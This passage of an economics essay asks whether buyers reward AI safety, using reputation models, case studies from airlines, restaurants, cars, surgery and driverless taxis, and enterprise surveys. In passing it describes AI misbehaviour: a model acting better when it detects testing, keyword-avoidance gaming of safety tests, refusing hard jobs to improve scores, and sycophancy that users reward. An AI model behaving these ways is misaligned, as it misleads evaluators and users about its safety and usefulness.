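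Akerlof pointed out that brand names and guarantees help to prevent this, but how well a brand name works depends on what buyers learn after the purchase. You learn what a hamburger tastes like by eating it, so a restaurant that serves bad ones will lose customers. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) drew attention to goods whose quality stays hidden even after the purchase, which economists call credence goods. The usual example is a repair, because if a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs well, the owner still doesn't know whether the old part was faulty. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that customers still have this worry after paying the bill.

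Buyers can see some qualities of an AI model but not others. A company soon learns whether an agent writes good code, but it may never learn whether the agent would have helped a criminal or what it would have done with a stolen password.

Competition doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) models a competitive market for such services and finds that it always contains some fraud. The result applies only loosely to AI, because an AI developer, unlike a mechanic, usually doesn't both diagnose the fault and sell the repair.

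### How long a reputation can hold

Reputation can protect quality that buyers discover only after a delay, if the delay is short enough. Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when this happens in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assume that no court will enforce the seller's promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. In their model, a seller can charge for high quality and deliver something cheaper, but by the next period every customer has heard about it and none will trust the seller again.

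Call the seller's profit per period H if it is honest and D if it cheats, and let r be the interest rate per period. Honesty brings in H every period forever, which is worth H/r today. Cheating brings in D once, which is worth D/(1 + r). The seller therefore keeps its promise if

D/H < (1 + r)/r.

Suppose a developer would triple its profit by dropping safety work that customers can't see, so D/H is 3. If the interest rate is 10% a year and customers find out within a year, the right-hand side is 11, far above 3, and the developer earns more by staying honest. But if customers take five years to find out, each period lasts five years and r is 61%. The right-hand side then falls to 2.6, and the developer earns more by cheating.

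| Years until customers find out | Honesty pays if D/H is below (10% a year) | Honesty pays if D/H is below (30% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The 30% column is for a developer that cares less about distant profits, perhaps because it doubts it will still be a leading company when they arrive. For it, a two-year delay is enough to make cheating profitable. Two years is a long time compared with the few months AI companies now take to replace their models.

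The threat of losing customers also works only if those customers are profitable. Klein and Leffler show that buyers must pay more than the product costs to make, so that the seller has something to lose. A price war between developers would therefore weaken the threat.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) calculates how much more than cost buyers must pay to keep a seller from cutting quality. Suppose a carefully made model costs 100 a year to supply to a customer and a carelessly made one costs 80, with interest at 10%. If customers discover the difference after a year, a price of 102 is enough to keep the developer careful. If they discover it after five years, the price must be about 112. If they have only a 1% chance of discovering it each year, the price must be 300. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of quality that can be hard to detect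 even after purchase.

Real customers don't all hear about every failure, either. Klein and Leffler note that the price must be higher still if news of failures spreads poorly or if new customers keep arriving who haven't heard about them. Both conditions seem likely for AI, because businesses are still adopting it and a company whose agent has leaked client files has good reasons to keep quiet.

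### How much a buyer can learn from a clean record

Buyers might hope to judge a model by its record. If the model has a probability p of failing badly on any task, the chance that it completes n tasks without a bad failure is (1 − p)^n. When this chance is below 5%, a buyer who has seen n tasks without a bad failure can rule out p with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, which statisticians call the rule of three.

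A buyer therefore needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A company that gives its agent 200 tasks a month would take twelve and a half years to reach that number. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million would take it 1,250 years. These figures assume that the company notices every failure, that its tasks are typical of future ones and that the developer never updates the model. A company that notices only half of failures needs twice as many tasks.

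Choosing between suppliers is harder still. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 tasks and another once in 20,000, and a buyer manages to run 30,000 tasks on each. On average, the riskier model will fail three times and the safer one 1.5 times, but there is about a 32% chance that the safer model will fail at least as often as the riskier one. A buyer that relied on its own records would often see no reason to pay more for the safer model, and would sometimes see a reason to avoid it.

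Someone who could see the records of 1,000 companies, such as the developer, an insurer or a public testing body, could learn in a week what would take a single customer a decade. If each company runs 200 tasks a month, their agents together complete 30,000 tasks in less than five days. But pooling ordinary records helps only with failures that happen in ordinary use. The records provide little evidence about a new model, or about what happens when someone deliberately misuses the AI to attack a power grid.

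### Paying for one task and losing another

Demand could reduce the safety that buyers can't see, as well as failing to reward it. In a 1991 paper, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed employees who have several tasks. If an employer pays for the task it can measure, and time spent on that task leaves less for the rest, the employee will neglect the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time teaching pupils to think for themselves. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares a lot about the unmeasured work may do better to pay a fixed salary.

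A developer with 100 safety researchers faces a similar choice. Suppose x of them work on errors that customers notice and y work on preventing rare catastrophes. The developer values the results at v√x + t√y, so each extra researcher on either problem adds less than the one before. If v and t are equal, it assigns 50 researchers to each. If customers then start paying for a reduction in visible errors and v doubles, the best split becomes 80 and 20. Work on catastrophes falls by more than half, although the developer cares about them just as much.

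This result depends heavily on the limit of 100. If the developer could hire as many researchers as it wanted at the same salary, it would raise x from 50 to 200 and leave y at 50, so demand for reliability would not reduce the hidden work. The argument therefore depends on whether skilled researchers, and the computing power they need for experiments, are in short supply. They probably are when a company is growing fast, at least for a while.

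The safety research that AI companies publish only partly fits the multitask argument. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better ways to train models with human feedback, which can make a chatbot more helpful as well as better behaved. None was mainly about keeping control of an AI system that might act against its developer's wishes, or about dangers from AI systems interacting. But 24% were on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and its commercial benefits are indirect. The count leaves out unpublished research and is more than two years old.

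A developer can also improve its score on a safety measure without making its model safer. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024), in *Safe AI Made in the EU*, give the example of a test that checks whether a model avoids certain keywords. The developer could train the model to avoid those words while it still produces unsafe content in other ways. A buyer who paid for good results on this test would get very little safety.

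### The early case for AI, and the best reply to it

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, applied much of this reasoning to AI in 2019. They objected to waiting to see which systems fail, because this leaves buyers and the public exposed in the meantime and is a terrible way to discover a failure nobody can reverse. They expected the problem to grow, because people would rely on more capable systems in more places where failures do serious harm.

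They also pointed out that theories of hidden quality mostly assume the seller knows how good its product is. An AI developer may not know, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. A developer that overrates its model's safety will do too little to make it safe, even if its customers would pay for more safety.

Very fast progress could make matters worse. Askell and colleagues argue that if a company could leap years ahead of everyone else, the reward might depend little on what today's customers think. This resembles a case in which Klein and Leffler found that reputation fails completely. If everyone knows when a seller will make its last sale, the seller has no reason to be honest in the final period. Buyers therefore won't pay for quality then, which removes the reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty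 about the end date can prevent this, and AI companies face a great deal of such uncertainty.

The best reply is that rare failures may have the same causes as the failures customers see. If so, training an agent to follow small instructions would also make it less likely to ignore an important one, and customers would pay for that training because they notice when an agent ignores small instructions.

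Some evidence supports this. In OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor, the rate of minor misbehaviour fell by 30% and the number of serious flags by 53%. But the two models differ in many ways, so the falls may not have had a common cause. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more useful. They also expect companies to invest in making models behave sensibly in unfamiliar situations, because this lets them sell AI for higher-stakes work.

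The reply doesn't cover other dangers. A criminal who uses an AI system to break into a hospital's computers also wants it to be reliable, and fewer errors make it more dangerous. Customers may even like some bad behaviour. Delaney and colleagues mention chatbots that claim to share whatever opinions the user expresses. They also warn that some ways of stopping AI agents from seeking power could make the agents worse at the long, complicated jobs that customers want done.

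Fixing shared causes also protects people only if the developer keeps the visible improvement. Suppose an agent carries 10 units of tail risk, of which four come from causes that also produce everyday errors and six come from elsewhere. A new method halves the everyday errors and the four units that share their causes, so the total falls to 8. The developer then lets the agent do twice as much work unsupervised, which doubles both the everyday errors and the tail risk. Customers see as many errors as at the start and have no complaint, but the tail risk is now 4 + 12 = 16. If all 10 units had come from shared causes, the risk would have returned to 10, and the developer would have used up the whole gain without making anything worse.

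Researchers could test how much the causes of everyday and severe failures overlap by taking many copies of one model and training half of them to make fewer of the errors that customers complain about. A separate team, without knowing which copies had been trained this way, would then look for severe failures in situations the training hadn't covered, including some in which the model had no sign that anyone was watching. Customers who pay for reliability would be buying protection against both kinds of failure if severe failures fell about as much as everyday ones, but not if severe failures stayed as common or just became harder to find.

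Comparing models already on the market would be cheaper, but newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety work of every kind, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one change. With either approach, the team couldn't rely on normal use to produce enough severe failures. If they occurred in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, the team would see only about three in 30,000, so it would have to design situations that make them much more likely.

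## The record of other industries: when customers rewarded safety

Airline passengers, diners and car buyers also see only part of the safety they pay for, and economists have measured how they respond to the part they see. Most of these studies compare customers' behaviour before and after a failure or the publication of a score. They can show whether demand raises safety, but they are weaker evidence of how much of each safety gain a company keeps rather than trades for something else.

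### Airlines after crashes

Insurance covers most of a crash's direct cost to an airline, but not the loss of passengers who go elsewhere. If customers punish unsafe airlines, ticket sales and share prices should therefore fall after a crash. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) studied fatal US accidents between 1960 and 1985, comparing each airline's traffic after a crash with the traffic expected without it. They found almost no effect before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes. In 13 later accidents, the airline lost a total of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, or about 1% of a year's, and even this was hard to distinguish from chance.

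Airlines' share prices fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day after a crash with passengers on board, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. That is far less than the cost of the deaths. Passengers' reactions probably didn't cause all of the fall. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) studied 34 crashes that involved pilot error and found a drop of about 2.3% over two days. They estimated that higher insurance premiums accounted for a third to a half of that drop.

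In later cases, the effect of a crash varies more in size but still fades. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* cites a study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999 in which airlines lost about 22% of their monthly traffic after a crash, for two and a half months on average. Zotova's *Post-crash airline pricing* (2017) found that Alaska Airlines' fares fell relative to its competitors' only in the months right after its crash in 2000. After an American Airlines jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the airline's shares were 2.5% lower the next day and 4.5% lower four days later, according to Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025).

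Jeju Air, a South Korean budget airline, suffered much more after a crash in December 2024 killed 179 people. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Jeju Air Passengers Plunge 37% Following Muan Airport Disaster Impact* that its passenger numbers soon fell by 37%, compared with 11.8% for all Korean airlines. In 2025, it carried 8% fewer passengers on 7% fewer flights, its revenue fell by 18%, and it made a loss, according to Bizhankook (2026). But from January to May 2026 it carried 19.8% more passengers than a year earlier, the most of any Korean budget airline, according to Herald Business' *Cumulative passengers from January to May up 19.8% year on year*.

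Passengers may care about safety even though these reactions are short-lived. If a crash was mostly bad luck, it is weak evidence about the airline's next flight, and passengers may be right to ignore it. Savage notes that statisticians usually can't tell the safety records of similar airlines apart. That also means an airline that became somewhat safer than its rivals couldn't prove it to passengers, which Savage thinks is why airlines rarely compete on safety.

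Investors have sometimes reacted more to a regulator's response to a crash than to the crash. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, killing 273 people, the airline's shares fell by about 2%, which Gordon Karels (1989) could not distinguish from chance. They fell by 5.3% when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded every DC-10 in the country. Shares in other airlines that flew the plane fell by 2.9%.

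### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had been scoring the restaurants for years, but customers hadn't seen the results. From January 1998, a score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

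Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and confidential sales tax data. Inspectors came at random times, so for several months some restaurants had a grade card while others were still waiting for one. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its inspection score did. Compulsory cards then raised revenue by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and lowered it by 1% at C restaurants. The gain for an A restaurant with average sales of $260,000 a year was nearly $15,000. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%.

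So customers did reward safety once they could see it, but scoring above 90 brought a restaurant no extra business. Scores had followed a smooth curve before the cards, but afterwards they spiked at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think the main reason is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed an A. Restaurants also had no financial reason to aim higher, since one that scored 97 could slip to 90 without losing customers. Similarly, a developer facing a fixed standard in Trammell's model can trade any safety above that standard for speed or capability. According to the Transparency Policy Project, 83% of restaurants had an A by 2003, up from 58% when the program began.

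Jin and Leslie also estimated that compulsory grades cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. Officials and commentators cited this figure in many other places that were considering restaurant grades, but a later study undermined it. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently from a single egg ranch, had hit Southern California a few years earlier and was fading just as grading began. In neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found the same apparent effect there.

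Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles still stands out when compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it is not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Such an effect might explain part of the fall in 1998, but salmonella rates in both Los Angeles and Orange County had been dropping since at least 1996.

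Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so customers still seem to have rewarded better grades. Restaurants' grades rose, but it is doubtful that fewer people became ill.

The way a score appears can change how customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes how researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to post restaurant hygiene scores online. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to the others. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants cut intentions to buy by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

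### Crash-test ratings

Car testers can crash cars themselves instead of waiting for accidents. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only one front corner of the car hits a barrier, at 64 km/h. In the results for small SUVs, published in May 2013, the Subaru Forester was one of the two best and the Jeep Patriot was one of the five worst.

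*Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships soon after the test results came out. The managers reported that sales of the Subaru Forester had risen by 14% and sales of the Jeep Patriot had fallen by 2%. "Safety sells," IIHS's president concluded in *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*. But the survey relied on what dealers told IIHS, which ran the test. Dealers also reported that sales of all Subarus had risen by 11%, so the Forester did only slightly better than the brand as a whole, though IIHS thinks a good result can help a whole brand. Subaru had also just released a redesigned Forester, which would have attracted buyers anyway.

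There is better evidence that ratings change how companies design cars. The US government has run crash tests since the late 1970s, and *Vehicle Safety*, a 2005 report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency, credits the tests with encouraging manufacturers to make safer vehicles. By then, however, scores had risen so high that they differed little between cars, and carmakers had little to gain from improving further. The new IIHS test distinguished between cars again, rating 49 of 118 models from 2015 good and 21 poor, and several models did better after a redesign.

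Most of these tests measure how well a car protects the people inside it, so buyers have a selfish reason to care about the results. But the tests can also reward designs that shift danger to other people. A heavier car, for example, usually protects its occupants better in a collision but does more damage to a lighter car.

### When surgeons chose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The states wanted to help patients find better surgeons and push other surgeons to improve. But surgeons can see signs of risk that the adjustment misses, so they can improve their scores by turning away the patients most likely to die.

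Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and ten very ill ones, of whom 15% die. The surgeon's published death rate is 3.3%. If the surgeon refuses the ten very ill patients, the published rate falls to 2%. But if 30% of those ten die without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 3.3 to 4.8.

These numbers are invented, but Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found evidence of this kind of selection in national data on elderly heart patients (*Is More Information Better?*). The report cards did some good by increasing the proportion of sicker patients who went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases (NBER, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*). On balance, though, Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards raised spending and worsened health, particularly for sicker patients, and left patients worse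 off at least in the short run.

### Driverless taxis: Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis are the closest of these cases to AI agents, because a company releases software that acts without supervision and must decide how much freedom to give it. In 2023 two companies offered them in San Francisco: Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

On October 2 of that year, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. The department said the cars were not safe for the public to use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service across the country. In December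 2024, General Motors said it would stop funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Cruise's customers had little chance to punish it, because the regulator took the taxis off the road first. The injured woman wasn't a customer, so she could not have protected herself by choosing a safer taxi company. Riders who were never in danger themselves might have kept using Cruise.

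Waymo kept its permits and grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. It also publishes comparisons between its crashes and those expected of human drivers over the same distance. The first figures below come from TechYes (2023), the second from eWeek, and the rest from Waymo, with the March 2026 update as reported by EVwire.

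| Driverless miles covered | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million (2023) | 85% | Not given |
| 56 million (2025) | Not given | 85% |
| 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 82% | 94% |
| 270 million (to June 2026) | 82% | 95% |

Waymo therefore kept its safety advantage over human drivers through a huge expansion. During this period it also took on harder driving, adding new cities and, in November 2025, beginning to carry passengers on freeways. The published comparison can't show how safe the freeway trips are because, as Waymo explains, it uses human crash rates for surface streets.

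It is harder to tell whether Waymo kept its later safety gains. The reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% through the last three updates, although Waymo presumably kept improving its software. It may have used the improvements to drive in harder conditions without worsening its overall safety record. Or the improvements may have done little to prevent minor crashes. Year-by-year crash rates for the same streets would help distinguish these explanations.

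The figures for serious injuries seem more encouraging, but they rest on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes where humans would have had 58. The March figures also imply about three, so Waymo seems to have driven the next 50 million miles with almost no serious crashes. But it had roughly a 50% chance of doing so even if its crash rate had not improved.

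Every extra Waymo trip carries some risk, but if it replaces a trip with a human driver, total injuries should fall. By contrast, an AI agent that works an extra hour without supervision may not replace anything more dangerous.

Riders weren't put off, but this doesn't show that they were paying for safety. Waymo was also adding cars and cities, and after Cruise closed, its riders had few other driverless taxis to choose from. Regulators have remained the more visible check. When a Waymo car hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation, The Verge Today reported. Waymo also knew from Cruise's experience that a bad crash, or a misleading account of one, could end its right to operate. That gives it a strong reason to keep risk well below the level regulators would reject, but not necessarily to keep every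 safety gain beyond that.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Customers rewarded safety most clearly where three conditions held:

- the harm fell on the buyer
- somebody could observe failures, or signs of them, often enough to count
- a trusted outsider published a score that buyers could compare

General-purpose AI meets the first condition only for some harms. A company whose agent deletes its files has a strong reason to look for a better one. When the same model harms strangers, the company has less reason to switch because, like a Cruise rider who reads about the injured pedestrian, it was not harmed itself.

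Everyday AI errors are common enough to count, but severe failures, like plane crashes, are too rare for most customers to count. Restaurant inspectors and car testers avoid this problem by measuring something that predicts harm, such as the cleanliness of a kitchen or the results of a staged crash. Testers can stage dangerous situations for AI too, but an AI model, unlike a car's bumper, may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Even ordinary software can do this. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, until US regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. The hospital data from Los Angeles also suggest that scores can rise without much change in the harm they are supposed to predict.

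The third condition is difficult to meet because AI lacks a natural unit of comparison. Waymo can report crashes per mile, and a mile is a standard unit even though some miles are harder to drive than others. A failure rate per task would mean something different for each company using AI, since one may use a model to summarise emails while another lets it run software at a power station. A developer might also improve its score as the surgeons did, by making the model refuse difficult jobs. Customer complaints would limit how far this could go, but they would be about lost capability rather than a misleading safety score.

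Even a good test could stop rewarding improvement once most developers passed it, as the Los Angeles grades did above 90 points. Crash testers responded to this problem by introducing a harder test. An AI tester would probably have to do so much more often, because developers replace their models every few months.

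## Surveys and experiments: what buyers say and what they choose

Companies that buy AI say they care more about safety than price, but they mostly use "safety" to mean accurate answers, secure data and compliance with the law. In July 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 3,003 US managers who influence business decisions, including 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees, how important each of 12 factors was in deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. According to its report, *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), 78% of managers at these largest companies rated the accuracy and quality of outputs very important, 75% gave that rating to security, privacy and data handling, and 73% gave it to legal, risk and compliance requirements. Total cost came eighth, at 52%.

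A manager can call a factor important without giving anything up, though. The percentages imply that the average manager at the largest companies called about five or more of the 12 factors very important, so that rating doesn't show which factor a manager would put first.

Morning Consult also asked managers about changes their companies had actually made. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI setup in the past year, 49% gave better quality or performance as a major reason, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance, and 22% gave lower cost. Worries about data therefore seem to affect purchases, although these answers are managers' own accounts, and managers could name several reasons.

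### Does anyone have enough capability?

In models of how a developer divides a safety gain, the developer keeps part of the gain as safety only if customers' demand for capability levels off. Two surveys by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz give mixed evidence on whether it does. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability as reasons to choose a model. One buyer said that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now".

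That sounds like demand levelling off, but the same buyer said that price had become much more important as a result. The models leave out the possibility that customers who have enough capability will ask for a cheaper product instead of a safer one.

Demand for models that can do harder work showed no sign of levelling off. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. Buyers who had chosen Anthropic's models for programming and data analysis consistently gave rapid gains in capability as the reason. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision makers in the summer of 2025 and also found that they picked the best-performing models over cheaper and faster ones.

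Only 11% of Menlo's respondents had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Changing supplier may also be getting harder, since buyers told Wang and colleagues that switching the model behind an agent can mean rewriting pages of instructions and rechecking every step. A developer risks losing less business from a failure when its customers can't easily leave.

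Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, so both have a stake in these answers. The executives in the 2026 survey were not a random sample, and companies unusually advanced in AI may be over-represented.

### Errors, leaks and worse

Some surveys make it hard to tell what buyers mean by safety. In a 2024 Menlo Ventures survey quoted by Willison (2024), 46% of organisations gave "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving to a new model, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. This may not show demand for safer models, because a company afraid of leaking its client list would give the same answer as one afraid that the model might help someone make a weapon, and the first fear is probably far more common. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), which covers 306 senior IT and AI executives in 38 countries, similarly found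 that companies prioritise security and how well AI works with their other software.

A survey for Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) separates the risks better. Respondents said which AI risks their organisations considered relevant and which they were actively working to reduce. The consulting firm McKinsey ran the survey with the AI Index, starting in December 2025, and MUFG (2026) reports a sample of nearly 500.

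| Risk | Consider it relevant | Work to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |

Almost as many companies work on inaccuracy as worry about it, but the share that worry about autonomous or unintended actions is 15 percentage points higher than the share that work on them. Very few consider physical safety or national security. They may be right about their own use of AI, since a retailer's chatbot is unlikely to injure anyone, but a retailer has no reason to consider what criminals might do with the same model.

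Most companies also have no bad experience to learn from. In the same survey, 87% said they had had no AI incident, and 8% said they had.

These questions asked about risks, not about choosing a supplier. Morning Consult, Menlo Ventures and Andreessen Horowitz did ask about choosing a supplier, but their write-ups don't discuss whether buyers look at a developer's record on severe misuse or loss of control. Some managers may have had such dangers in mind when they said that "legal, risk and compliance requirements" mattered, but the results don't distinguish them from managers who were thinking of privacy law.

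In the AI Index survey, 62% of respondents named security and risk as an obstacle to using agents at full scale, compared with 38% who named technical limitations. This is the survey's clearest sign that safety could sell, since a developer that made its agents safer could presumably sell more of them to these companies.

This would reward the safety gain but also offset some of it, because the companies would give safer agents more work. Trammell expects offsetting to be strongest where fear has been holding people back. The extra work might well be worth the extra risk. Still, the 62% is much better evidence that demand encourages safety research than that demand preserves the resulting safety gains.

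Distrust doesn't always stop companies from using AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,700 decision makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said AI agents play some part in decisions at their organisation, but only 66% said they trust agentic AI.

Yen (2026), in *Your enterprise customers don’t know how to buy AI*, found a similar tension in a survey of 123 executives and senior managers. They wanted AI that does whole jobs by itself, and complained about tools that wait to be prompted. They also had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance. About 70% didn't measure what AI was doing for them. Yen, who invests in companies that sell AI to businesses, treats this as a sales problem, but it is also a safety problem. A company that doesn't know how much time its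 AI saves is unlikely to notice if serious errors fall by a third.

### Bidding for a tool after watching it fail

In an experiment, researchers can control what buyers see and attach money to their choices. For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

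After each bid, a computer drew a random price. Participants who bid at least that much paid the price drawn, not their bid, and used the tool. Those who bid less kept the money. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid exactly what using the tool is worth to you. If you bid more, you might pay more than it's worth to you, and if you bid less, you might miss a price you would have been happy to pay.

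| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a turn if the tool keeps failing at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People paid less for a tool they had seen fail more often, as the optimistic view predicts. But their bids fell by only about six cents from the first row to the last, while the value in the last column (the success rate times 50 cents) fell by 20 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do it well. Even so, a developer that cut its error rate from 50% to 10% would have collected less than a third of the improvement's calculated value.

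Anthis and colleagues also had the tool fail on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex ones for others. The researchers expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more because they are more surprising, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If buyers of agents react the same way, they may ignore a warning sign, because a system that fails at something simple could be hard to predict on other tasks. In this study, though, the two patterns were about equally easy to spot, so participants may have been right to treat them alike.

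All these failures were visible, and each cost a participant less than a dollar. The method would not work for rare failures. Cutting the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 makes a 50-cent attempt worth only 0.0025 cents more, which a sensible bidder would ignore. Rare failures should affect a bid only when they are extremely expensive, and researchers can't ethically impose such losses on participants.

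### Paying to keep people out

Surveys can come closer to a real purchase by making people choose between whole products. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, or neither. The subscriptions varied at random in monthly price, whether people review the conversations, whether the company trains its AI on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content.

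Because price varied too, Zou could work out the monthly price rise that would put users off as much as each feature did. It was $11.20 for human review, $6.46 for sponsored answers and $2.97 for training on conversations. For highly sensitive tasks, the figure for human review rose to $15.24.

Unlike a rating of importance, this design forces people to give something up, but they didn't spend any money. Zou treats the figures as relative values, not as market prices. In the same survey, more than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

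The experiment is about data handling. No plan was safer or more capable than another, so the results can't show how users would trade safety against capability. They may still matter for safety, because users would pay most to remove human review, and having staff read suspicious conversations is one way to catch people who misuse AI.

Zou also asked which companies users trust. Of the people who used Claude, 76% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. Either using Claude builds trust, or people who already trust it are more likely to use it, and a single survey can't show which. If use builds trust, then trust depends on what people see in everyday use, which would include manners and accuracy but very little about the risk of rare, severe failures.

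### When users reward a fault

Customers may ignore some kinds of safety, and they may also prefer a less safe product. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The same people had rated answers from various chatbots two years earlier. One version was the original model, and another received a written description of the user. A third was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and the fourth was trained on the same ratings in a way that also adapted it to each person.

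Participants scored each conversation out of 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The bidding rules were like those for the diagram tool, but the money was imaginary. Compared with the original, they bid 43 cents a week more for the personalised version, 33 cents more for the version trained on pooled ratings, and 22 cents less for the one with the written description.

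To find out what people liked, Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score the chatbots' answers from 1 to 10 for several traits. One was sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement, undeserved flattery and reluctance to contradict the user. The two trained versions scored half a point higher for sycophancy than the others. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher, even among conversations of similar length that were alike in the other traits.

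Multiplying the two figures suggests that flattery added about 1.1 points to the ratings of the trained versions, which beat the original by four to six points. By the same calculation, being specific instead of vague added about 2.2 points. Users therefore seem to have rewarded useful specificity more than flattery, but flattery may account for about a fifth of the improvement. These estimates are rough because the researchers didn't vary flattery separately, and a pleasant conversation could produce both more flattery and a higher rating.

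The finding is awkward for the optimistic view because users experienced the fault as quality. A developer that trains its model on what people prefer will tend to make it more flattering without meaning to, and a developer that removes the flattery may see its ratings drop. (Developers can overrule the ratings, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.)

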